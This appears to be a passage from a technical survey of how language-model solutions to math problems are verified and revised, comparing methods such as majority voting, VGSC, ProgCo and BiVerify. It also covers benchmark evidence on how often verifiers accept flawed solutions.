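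Much more elaborate checking doesn't always do better. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of small steps, has language models check each one, and declines to answer if it can't get every step approved. The system wrote about 44,800 tokens per problem, versus 5,300 for one solution, so the researchers compared it with a vote among eight solutions that also declined when agreement was low.

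On 100 difficult science questions, the step checks and the vote each answered 35% of the time. The step checks were right on 87.6% of the questions they answered, and the vote on 82.9%. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test is too small to show which is better. A vote among 30 solutions answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of those, but it used 1.57 times as many total tokens as the step checks.

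### Checking only when the solutions disagree

A vote can also show where checking is worthwhile. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small solvers write four solutions to each problem and kept the answer if all four agreed. Otherwise, they gave a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, one solution for each distinct answer and had it choose among them without the vote counts.

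The table shows accuracy in percent. Half of the problems in each set are altered versions of the originals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was one of the solvers for GSM8K.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of four | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Solver checks its own solutions, structured review | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| Larger model, structured review | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
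| Larger model, free-form review | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Best possible choice | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

The free-form review increased token use by 21% to 69% over generating the four solutions alone. Its selections were close to the best possible on GSM8K and achieved most of the available gain on the other datasets.

A weak checker does harm because it overrides a more reliable vote count. On a development sample from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. An answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time, or about 0.11 to 1. Choosing the answer with one vote over the answer with three is justified only if the checker is more than 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. This ratio was 1.6 when the solvers checked themselves and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

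AgentV-RL returns the candidate with the highest score and ignores how many candidates share its answer. If 80 of the 128 candidates agree on an answer and one outlier scores slightly higher, it returns the outlier. A weighted vote would add up the scores of all the candidates that share an answer and choose the answer with the highest total. Zhang, Fu and colleagues could have tried this on the scores they already had. FOBAR gained from combining its backward score with vote counts, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) studies hybrids that do the same with single-pass scorers.

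Agrawal and colleagues' results also suggest that a detailed procedure can make a check less accurate. Their structured review required the model to quote each fact that a solution relied on, mark whether it matched the problem, and test the conditions of the method. The same model did better without the structured review, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, mainly because the review led it to withhold approval from many correct solutions to hard problems. AgentV-RL may not have this weakness, because its plan-and-check procedure is different and its model was trained on it.

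The larger model's choices weren't compared with a vote among eight solutions, or with the answers it would have given by solving the problems itself. The larger model had also helped approve the altered problems, but the gains persisted on the original problems.

### Guiding the solver while it writes

To reach right answers that the solver would seldom find unaided, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, apply the verifier during the writing and take a majority vote at the end. Their method, VGSC, uses two scores for each proposed step:

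- V, from a process reward model, estimates whether the step is correct.
- Q̂, from a second model, estimates whether a solution that continues from this step will reach the right answer.

The solver proposes a step, and the program accepts it with probability

w = (V · Q̂)^α

where α sets how strongly the scores influence the choice. If the program rejects the step, the solver proposes another, up to five times. If all five fail, the program picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to w/(1 − w). It builds five solutions independently in this way.

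Suppose one proposal restates the problem, with V = 0.95 and Q̂ = 0.40, and another makes progress, with V = 0.90 and Q̂ = 0.80. With α = 1, their chances of acceptance are 0.38 and 0.72. With α = 5, they are 0.008 and 0.19, so the second proposal is about 24 times as likely to be accepted, although the program will usually reject both.

Q̂ concerns an answer that hasn't been written yet, so neither score is a backward check. A step can pass a forward check without helping to solve the problem, and Q̂ addresses this weakness, which matters more during writing than afterwards. In one example, a search guided only by V kept calculating correct terms of a sequence and never started the argument that the problem needed.

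Fadeeva and colleagues tested VGSC on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of science, commonsense and logic questions. The solver was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and the verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process model that did best in the AgentV-RL comparison. The last column is their estimate of the computation per problem, in trillions of operations.

| Method | Solutions | Average accuracy | MATH accuracy | Tokens written | Computation |
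|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 2,928 | 9.1 |
| Majority vote | 25 | 56.2 | 76.5 | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote | 5 | 54.5 | 78.0 | 2,964 | 52.0 |
| Weighted vote | 25 | 59.4 | 80.5 | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Beam search using Q̂, then a vote | 5 | 60.7 | 79.0 | 12,639 | 216.5 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 5 | 63.1 | 81.1 | 15,179 | 290.2 |

VGSC has the highest average, 3.7 points above a weighted vote among 25 solutions, and uses about 15% more computation. On MATH, the difference is only 0.6 points. The process model was trained on MATH problems, so its scores are already good there and guiding the solver adds little.

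The number of tokens generated is a poor measure of how much computation a method needs. Weighted voting requires generating about as many tokens as plain voting over the same number of solutions, but it takes almost six times the computation because a 7-billion-parameter model has to process everything that a 1.5-billion-parameter model generates.

It is fairer to compare the weighted vote among five solutions with the plain vote among 25, since the two use roughly the same amount of computation. The weighted vote scores higher on MATH, 78.0% to 76.5%, and the two tie on OlympiadBench, the harder mathematics set. The plain vote scores higher on science, commonsense and logic, by 1.9, 3.4 and 4.6 points. Even a scorer that generates no text can therefore be a worse use of computation than more votes when the questions are unlike its training problems.

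The theory behind VGSC holds less often than the paper suggests. If the scores are accurate and the program accepts a step before reaching its limit of five proposals, it samples from exactly the intended distribution. With α = 1, that distribution is the solver's own, restricted to correct solutions. But the program reached the limit at 46% of steps with α = 1, which the paper calls relatively infrequent. With α = 10, which gave the best results, it reached the limit at 67% of steps.

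Bad scores can also make the solver choose a wrong answer when it would have been right without them. One question asks whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. A plain vote produced the right answer, but the verifier gave higher scores to solutions based on the claim that "pink" is unrelated in meaning to the other two words. Both the weighted vote and VGSC then answered no.

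### When a two-way check is worth its cost

On problems like GSM8K, a vote or a single-pass process model is usually enough. In Agrawal and colleagues' work, three-quarters of the GSM8K problems needed no check because the four solutions already agreed. The best process model in the AgentV-RL comparison beat the two-way verifier with about a tenth of the compute for checking. Single-pass models also make sense for harder mathematics when the problems resemble their training data.

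A scorer that uses little compute is less reliable when candidates go wrong by misreading the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from the input made little difference to how well some reward models chose among solutions. Such a model could easily choose a neat solution that answers the wrong problem, such as one that counts triples with repeated integers when the question asks for distinct ones. Both of AgentV-RL's agents compare the solution with the problem's conditions, so the extra tokens they use might be worthwhile here.

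Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for most proofs and is awkward for code. *V₁* (2026) notes this limitation and has the model compare candidates in pairs instead. At equal budgets, pairwise comparison selected better candidates than scoring them one at a time, as AgentV-RL does. *V₁* compares only some of the pairs, because 128 candidates make 8,128 pairs.

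For problems with a definite answer, a sensible compromise is to vote first and check only the most common answers. Checking one candidate for each of the top four answers would cut AgentV-RL's token use for checking from 1.07 million to about 33,000, though nobody has tested it this way. Checking two or three candidates per answer would be safer, because a single candidate may poorly represent the reasoning behind its answer.

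On very hard problems, agreement among solutions is not a reliable reason to skip the check. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, the four solutions agreed 10% of the time, and 46% of the answers they agreed on were wrong. When all four give the same wrong answer, choosing among them can't help, but a verifier that rejects them can send the problem back to the solver.

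## Revising a solution until it passes both checks

In BiVerify, one language model writes a solution, checks it backward and then forward, and revises it whenever a check fails. BiVerify accepts a solution only when the same version has passed both checks.

For the backward check, the model first writes a plan using only the problem and the final answer, so mistakes in the reasoning can't shape the plan. The plan may be to substitute the answer into an equation, test whether it lies in the allowed range, or recount a set. In a second call, the model sees the whole solution, carries out the plan and returns a pass or a fail.

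For the forward check, the model lists the solution's key claims and tests them in order. If the problem asks for every solution, a full count or a largest value, the list includes the claim that the answer is complete. Testing this claim can catch errors that substitution misses. For example, substituting 5 into x² = 5x confirms that 5 is a solution but doesn't reveal that 0 is also one. The model sends the first claim that fails back for revision, along with the evidence against it.

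Both checks can call the same mathematical tools, but Zou and colleagues treat the tools' output only as evidence. The model decides whether each check passes, as it does in AgentV-RL.

### The four moves

A scheduler records whether the current solution has passed each check, failed it or not yet taken it. After each check, it makes one of four moves:

- **Accept:** both checks have passed, so the loop ends.
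- **Switch:** this check passed, but the other hasn't, so the other comes next.
- **Update:** this check failed and the model has revised the solution. Both results return to "unknown", and the same check runs again.
- **Refine:** this check failed, but the solution stays as it is. The model rewrites the plan for the check and runs it again.

In this invented example, the solver has answered "1 and 6" to √(x + 3) = x − 3. The last two columns show the results after each move.

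| Check | Finding | Move | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Backward | Substituting 1 gives 2 on the left and −2 on the right | Update: the answer becomes 6 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2. Backward | Substituting 6 gives 3 on both sides | Switch | Pass | Unknown |
| 3. Forward | The plan demands that every step be reversible, and squaring isn't | Refine: the new plan asks whether squaring could lose a solution | Pass | Fail |
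| 4. Forward | Squaring can't lose a solution, and the revised text rules out 1 | Accept | Pass | Pass |

The third check's objection was wrong, and the refine move keeps that mistake from damaging a correct solution. However, the same model decides whether the solution or the plan is at fault, so it can also dismiss a valid objection.

Revising a solution cancels its earlier passes, because they were for a different solution. Suppose a solver answers x = 5 to x² = 5x. This passes the backward check, but the forward check finds that dividing by x lost a solution. If the solver then changes its answer to "0 and −5", the earlier backward pass doesn't cover −5, so keeping it could let a wrong answer through.

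Some evidence suggests that using a critic with no memory of earlier rounds also helps. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an attempt at an open problem in which a critic with that memory accepted the solution at seven different iterations, while a critic without it rejected every version. Human referees later judged the solution incomplete.

The main experiments allow at most four checks per problem. If BiVerify hasn't accepted a solution by then, it returns its latest one anyway, and the accuracy figures include these unaccepted solutions. Of the cases that used all four checks on the backward direction, only 30.1% ended with the right answer.

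### ProgCo's backward program

*ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, revises solutions using only a backward check. A model writes a checking program from the problem before it receives any solution. In one problem, a book costs $19.50 after a 25% discount, and the solver must find the original price. The program takes a proposed price, subtracts 25% and compares the result with $19.50. It accepts the correct price, $26. If a solver wrongly adds 25% to the sale price and answers $24.38, the program gets about $18.28 and rejects the answer.

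The model runs this program itself, in text, so the program can include functions that no ordinary interpreter could run, such as one that tests whether a response is structured as a letter. But the model can make arithmetic mistakes. Letting it use a real Python interpreter for calculations raised accuracy on competition problems by 0.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.2 for GPT-4o.

When the program rejects an answer, the model drafts a revision. If the revision changes the answer, the model compares the two versions, writes down lessons from the differences, and uses them to solve the problem again. It also revises the program in case the check was wrong.

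The comparison protects correct answers from bad feedback. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, the program wrongly rejected some correct answers, and revision turned 15% of these into wrong ones. Without the comparison and the fresh solution, that share rose to 35%, and overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%.

ProgCo can keep an answer and repair only its program, much like BiVerify's refine move. But it stops as soon as the program passes, so it never checks the reasoning and accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. BiVerify adds the forward check and requires the same solution to pass both checks.

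With up to three rounds of revision, ProgCo raised GPT-3.5 from 76.5% to 83.8% on GSM8K and from 36.2% to 44.2% on a sample of MATH. A majority vote among ten solutions reached 84.5% and 44.2%. GPT-4o, which started much higher, gained 0.7 and 2.8 points.

### BiVerify on 170 problems

Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 competition problems: 30 each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT February 2025, and 50 from AMO-Bench, which has Olympiad-level problems. They used four models in seven settings, some with extended thinking, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. The figures in the table are percentages of correct final answers, and every method started from the same initial solutions. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own work, had the highest average of the existing methods they tested.

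| Model | Thinking | First solution | Self-Refine | Backward only | Forward only | BiVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 44.1 | 50.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | High | 88.8 | 83.5 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 38.8 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 69.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 22.9 | 39.4 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low | 50.6 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
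| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Standard | 36.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Low | 37.6 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 45.9 |
| Average | | 45.6 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 |

BiVerify beats Self-Refine by an average of 13.5 points, with a 95% interval of 11.0 to 16.3. The interval reflects the choice of problems but not variation between runs, because each method ran only once on each problem in each setting.

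The seven settings give 1,190 cases, of which 647 began with a wrong answer and 543 with a right one.

| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 61 | 20 |
| ProgCo with Python | 79 | 23 |
| Backward only | 119 | 15 |
| Forward only | 210 | 22 |
| BiVerify | 261 | 22 |

BiVerify corrected 40% of the wrong answers and made 4% of the right ones wrong. It corrected 51 more answers than the forward check alone and made the same number of right answers wrong.

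As with AgentV-RL, some of BiVerify's 4.3-point lead over the forward-only version may come from the extra check rather than its direction. The forward-only version presumably stops once a solution passes one check, while BiVerify requires it to pass two. Zou and colleagues don't test a version that requires a solution to pass two forward checks.

The backward-only result is also hard to reconcile with the full system's. Within BiVerify, backward checks and the revisions they triggered produced a net gain of 199 right answers, while forward checks produced 40. The backward-only version gained 104. The two versions should behave alike until a solution first passes the backward check. After that, BiVerify can return to a backward check only at the fourth and last step. The published description doesn't explain why backward checks gained almost twice as much inside the full system, so the backward-only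 figure may understate what they can do.

### Wrong answers that passed at once

In 421 cases, the first solution passed the backward check and then the forward check, so BiVerify accepted it unchanged. About 81% of these answers were right. The other 19%, or about 80, were false positives, which made up about 12% of the 647 wrong first answers.

In the same figures, the checks passed about 341 of the 543 right answers at once and objected at least once to the other 202 or so. Some of those objections may have been valid criticisms of the reasoning. Only 22 of the right answers ended up wrong, which suggests that the refine move, or a careful revision, usually kept the answer right.

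### Where the gain comes from

BiVerify's three largest gains, of 27, 37 and 48 points, came with extended thinking turned off. The strongest setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with high thinking, scored 88.8% both before and after BiVerify. Turning on thinking raised that model's first-attempt accuracy by 44.7 points, more than the 27.1 points it gained from BiVerify with thinking off. Some of BiVerify's gain may therefore come from giving a model that answers quickly many more chances to reason.

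That can't be the whole explanation, because extra calls don't help every model equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 4.7 points in standard mode and 8.3 with low thinking. GPT-5.4 mini also finished higher with thinking off than with low thinking, though by only seven problems.

Zou and colleagues attribute the strongest setting's small gain to limited room for improvement. That setting had already solved all 120 problems outside AMO-Bench, but had got 19 of the 50 AMO-Bench problems wrong. BiVerify raised the AMO-Bench score by one problem and lowered the AIME 2024 score by one. The forward check alone did worse, lowering the AIME 2024 score by four.

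With GPT-5.4 mini and thinking off, BiVerify beat Self-Refine by 31.2 points, its largest lead in any setting, but the forward check alone reached the same score as BiVerify. BiVerify solved nine more problems than the forward check on AIME 2025 and BRUMO combined, and nine fewer on HMMT and AMO-Bench. Because single runs can differ this much, it is risky to conclude much from one cell of the table.

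The loop is also expensive. Zou and colleagues measured the average cost per problem for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking off, excluding the first solution.

| | ProgCo with Python | BiVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 22.0 | 27.8 |
| Tokens | 1,078,000 | 534,000 |
| Python runs | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| Minutes | 20.2 | 7.2 |

BiVerify uses fewer resources than ProgCo on every measure except calls. But 534,000 tokens would be enough for about 100 new solutions of 5,000 tokens each, if reading a token took as much compute as writing one. Reading usually takes less, and much of the total is probably text that the model rereads, so the real number of solutions would be lower, but still enough for a large majority vote.

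The only voting method in the comparison used three solutions and averaged 43.6%, which is worse than a single first solution. With the strongest setting, voting lowered the score from 88.8% to 77.6%. A vote among three ordinary solutions shouldn't lose 11 points, so this baseline is little evidence of how well voting would work.

Mirzaei argues that revision methods should be compared with a vote among independent attempts that use the same number of model calls. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, so they should be compared with a vote among seven attempts. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine did worse than repeated sampling when both used the same number of tokens. Training the critic may change that. In *Critique-RL* (2025), one answer revised with a trained critic's help beat a vote among 12 answers from a solver trained by reinforcement learning.

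### AgentV-RL's revisions

Zhang, Fu and colleagues also tested AgentV-RL as a source of feedback for revising solutions. The solver was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every verifier started with the same first solutions.

AgentV-RL's extra call to write suggestions could help because a verifier's verdict and explanation don't always agree. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples in which an untrained verifier rejects a wrong solution but ends its feedback with "Therefore, the final answer is actually correct." Such feedback is unlikely to prompt a solver to change its solution.

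The table shows the solver's accuracy after each round of revision. The first row is calculated from the accuracies and the reported shares of answers corrected and spoiled.

| | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solutions (implied) | 47.0 | 80.6 | 37.1 | 13.3 |
| AgentV-RL, round 1 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 75.6 | 40.0 |
| AgentV-RL, round 2 | 89.2 | 94.1 | 76.6 | 33.3 |
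| AgentV-RL, round 3 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B without verifier training, round 3 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 69.6 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, round 3 | 85.8 | 93.4 | 73.0 | 33.3 |

(The paper gives the third-round AIME24 scores as 33.0 and 26.0. The table uses the nearest whole number of problems out of 30.)

AgentV-RL's first-round accuracy on MATH500 is printed as 84.2%, probably a misprint for 88.0%. The results for the other five verifiers all imply that the solver started at 47.0%. AgentV-RL's feedback then led to corrections on 41.6% of all problems and made correct answers wrong on 0.6%, which gives 47.0 + 41.6 − 0.6 = 88.0%. The second round corrected another 2.4% and made another 1.2% wrong, so the printed second-round accuracy of 89.2% also requires a first-round accuracy of 88.0%.

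The AIME24 results have a smaller inconsistency. The reported changes imply an accuracy of 36.7% after the first round, but the printed accuracy is 40.0%, a difference of one problem. The second-round result fits the printed accuracy, so the error is probably in the reported changes.

The corrected figure raises AgentV-RL's advantage over plain Qwen3-4B after one round on MATH500 from 4.2 to 8.0 points. By the third round, the advantage is 5.0 points. Most of AgentV-RL's benefit comes from the first round. The other verifiers partly catch up later, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B catches up fully on AIME24.

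### Checking the work or supplying the answer

A verifier that can solve the problem may put all or most of the answer in its feedback. In the earlier polynomial example, AgentV-RL's objection includes the equation 3b + 20 = 26. The solver can get b = 2 directly from this equation without repairing its own method.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how large the difference in ability is. With thinking on, AgentV-RL's base model, Qwen3-4B, solves 97.0% of MATH-500 on its own. The report also gives scores for four of the verifiers when they solve problems themselves. The next table compares these scores with the accuracy Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached with each verifier's feedback.

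| Verifier | Solves MATH-500 alone | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 54.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (the solver itself) | 77.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 93.9 | 83.0 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 |

The two verifiers that can solve nearly every problem helped far more than the two that can't. This fits the idea that the verifiers give the solver the answers, but models that are good at solving problems are probably also better at finding errors. Zhang, Fu and colleagues don't report how often the feedback contained the final answer. A better test would be to tell the solver only which line is wrong and measure how much of the gain remains.

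The revision loop is a poor use of this verifier if the goal is a correct answer. Three rounds of AgentV-RL's feedback brought the solver to 89.8%, about seven points below Qwen3-4B's score when it answers the problems itself. On AIME24, Qwen3-4B averages 73.8%, while the loop never exceeded 40.0%. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* allowed very long answers, so the two approaches may use different amounts of compute, but the gap on AIME24 is large.

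The solver's low starting score also inflates the gain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 47.0% on MATH-500 here, but 77.6% in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. About 30 of the 43 points gained over three rounds would only bring the solver up to that reported score. When it criticised its own work, its score rose to 66.0% without a stronger model's help.

How much feedback helps also depends on the solver's ability to use it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) studied tasks without a single checkable answer. Larger critics didn't reliably produce larger improvements, but larger solvers improved more when given the same criticism. In mathematics, a strong verifier can compensate for a weak solver's limits by giving it the corrected number.

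BiVerify avoids the difference in ability by using one model throughout, but its tools can supply answers too. For the counting problem, a backward check would probably use a program to count all the triples and get 53,922, so the solver would only have to copy that number. Zou and colleagues don't compare BiVerify with the same model solving each problem from scratch with the same tools and token budget, a comparison that would show whether checking a solution adds anything.

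### When revision does harm

Revising a right answer can only preserve it or make it wrong. The better the solver, the more this matters. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A)R − AH

where A is the starting accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. For BiVerify, A = 0.456, R = 0.403 and H = 0.041, which gives the reported gain of 20 points. If R and H stayed the same for a solver that started at 88.8%, the gain would be about one point. Above about 91%, revision would lower accuracy.

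Revision can make right answers wrong, as it did in AgentV-RL's second round on GSM8K. The solver was already right on 94.6% of problems. Revision corrected 0.4% of the answers and spoiled 0.9%, so accuracy fell to 94.1%. On AIME24, the second round corrected no answers and spoiled two. Requiring both agents to approve a solution makes such losses more likely.

Revision can raise a model's overall accuracy even when it introduces many errors. Zhang tested 29 open models that revised their answers without tools or outside feedback. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K while changing 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings. All five revision prompts that Zhang compared on BoolQ had a negative average effect, including the ones that pushed harder for a change.

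Models sometimes reject a right answer they have already found. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a model's answer went from right to wrong as it reasoned for longer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. In one counting problem, it found the correct total of 220, then reasoned that it might have overcounted and changed the total to 198.

Revision seems safer when the answer is easy to check by substitution. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers to several kinds of problem. One was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and are easy to test once found. Revision turned right answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the SAT problems for any model, compared with up to 13.25% on two sets of general reasoning and expert questions. It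 also removed about two-thirds of the SAT errors on average. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the pattern supports BiVerify's choice to check backward first when an answer can be substituted.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, the solver can also reject an item in the verifier's bug report as mistaken. It then rewrites the disputed passage to prevent the same misreading, without having to change the mathematics.

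## How often flawed solutions are accepted, and what that costs

A verifier can accept a bad solution or reject a good one, so measuring it requires both the share of good solutions it accepts and the share of bad solutions it accepts. Plain accuracy doesn't separate the two, so if 80% of the candidates are good, a verifier that accepts everything is 80% accurate. Its balanced F1 score would be 0.

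Both numbers depend on which solutions count as good. If solutions are labeled only by their final answers, those that reach the right answer by luck count as good, so someone has to read the solutions to find out whether a verifier catches bad reasoning.

### Finding the first wrong step

For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics read solutions from 12 open models and marked the earliest wrong step, if any. Three experts had to agree on each solution, with up to two more added if they disagreed. About 30% of the solutions were discarded, mostly because the experts couldn't agree, leaving 3,400. A verifier has to identify the same step as the experts, or conclude that there is no error if they found none. The test ignores everything after the first error because it is often unclear whether a valid step that rests on a wrong one should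 count as correct.

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, which makes it easy to count the lucky ones.

| Problem set | Solutions with right answers | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The solvers were open models from 2024, so the exact shares won't carry over to current models. But the shares rose with problem difficulty for every solver tested.

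Lucky solutions also help explain why many process reward models did badly on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd's automatic labels mark a wrong step as correct whenever the solver recovers by luck, and the model trained on them had an average F1 of 31.5. BiPRM, trained on the same labels, averaged 30.2. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels scored 56.5, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored 87.9.

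### Proofs from stronger solvers

Researchers still use ProcessBench, for instance in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), but most of its problems have a single short answer, and the models that solved them were fairly weak. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, built from 80 recent Olympiad and university competition problems, most of which ask for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions. A team of 52 annotators marked all 1,860 steps and found only 42 solutions sound throughout.

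The table shows the percentages of sound solutions and of flawed solutions that some of the verifiers accepted. A verifier accepts a solution if it marks every step as correct.

| Verifier | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.1 | 20.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 | 83.5 |
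| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 44.4 | 18.3 |

The weaker language models accept too many flawed solutions. In one example, a verifier accepted a step that proved a claim for a single input and then stated it for all inputs. In another, it accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

The process reward model in the last row errs the other way, although it accepts 87% of the individual steps that are correct. Solutions average about nine steps. If its errors were independent, a sound nine-step solution would pass only 0.87⁹ = 29% of the time. (The percentages for this model fit a set of 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions, so Pandit and colleagues apparently scored it on half of the data.)

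Rejecting a flawed solution is easier than finding the flaw. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the published scores imply that it correctly identified the first error in only 107. In the other 41 rejected solutions, a solver acting on GPT-5's first objection would have started in the wrong place.

gpt-oss-20B's balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when it reasoned for longer in each review, but barely changed with a majority vote over as many as 16 short reviews. A verifier may therefore gain less from writing two short reviews, one in each direction, than from writing a single long one.

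Newer tests use research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) adds a set of research papers with known errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses 21 proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid. Its verifier re-examines every objection before accepting it, much as BiVerify can decide that a check was wrong. It still failed to verify three valid proofs.

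### Reading the work behind right answers

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* tests whether sampling more solutions eliminates those that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Three Llama models and three Qwen mathematics models attempted problems from MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH. A reward model chose among up to 256 candidates or guided a search step by step. A program then compared the final answers with the known ones, and people read the reasoning behind those that matched.

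The annotators looked for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer. By this fairly lenient standard, lucky solutions appeared with every solver, problem set and search method. The paper plots how often they occurred but doesn't give percentages. Accuracy generally rose with more candidates under both kinds of grading, but the gap between the two gradings persisted. Lucky solutions were more common on harder problems, and general models produced more of them than mathematical models did. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 70B.

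One of its examples would pass a backward check. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The solver assumes, without justification, that the expression equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and the right answer, 17. Substitution confirms that this expression stays within the limits, so 17 is possible, but the solver gives no argument that a larger value is impossible.

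In another example, Llama 3.1 70B organizes its solution to an AIME problem under seven headings, such as "Simplify the formula", but never writes down a formula. It then states the correct answer, 245, so a grader that compares only final answers gives the solution the same score as a full derivation.

Mang and colleagues trained a small solver with a reward for right final answers and gave it 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of the problems, but did so with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, and its verdicts agreed well with human ones (F1 of 0.90). The 26.7% could still be too high, because wrongly accepting one of the 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved with sound reasoning.

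Stronger solvers also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which all the small model's right answers had come about this way, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them through faulty reasoning. o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them through faulty reasoning. These problems were chosen because they were likely to produce bad reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

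### What an acceptance is worth

Someone using a verifier usually wants to know how likely an accepted solution is to be right. That depends on the solver as well as the verifier. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right candidates the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. Then the share of accepted candidates that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

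If 200 of 1,000 candidate solutions are right, a verifier that accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones accepts 180 right and 80 wrong, so 69% of the solutions it accepts are right. If it accepts only 2% of the wrong ones, it accepts 16 of them instead of 80, and that share rises to 92%. If it instead accepted every right solution and still accepted 10% of the wrong ones, the share would rise only from 69% to 71%. When most candidates are wrong, accepting fewer wrong solutions raises the share far more than accepting more right ones.

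On harder problems, a much larger share of the solutions the same verifier accepts are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 candidates are right, the verifier with the 10% error rate accepts 18 right solutions and 98 wrong ones, so 84% of what it accepts is wrong.

In Hard2Verify, 21% of the solutions were sound. GPT-5 accepted 36 sound and 10 flawed solutions, so 78% of its acceptances were correct. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 41 sound and 132 flawed ones, so only 24% of its acceptances were correct, hardly better than the 21% expected from choosing at random. In BiVerify, 19% of the immediately accepted answers were wrong. This is also a share of acceptances, and it would change with a different solver.

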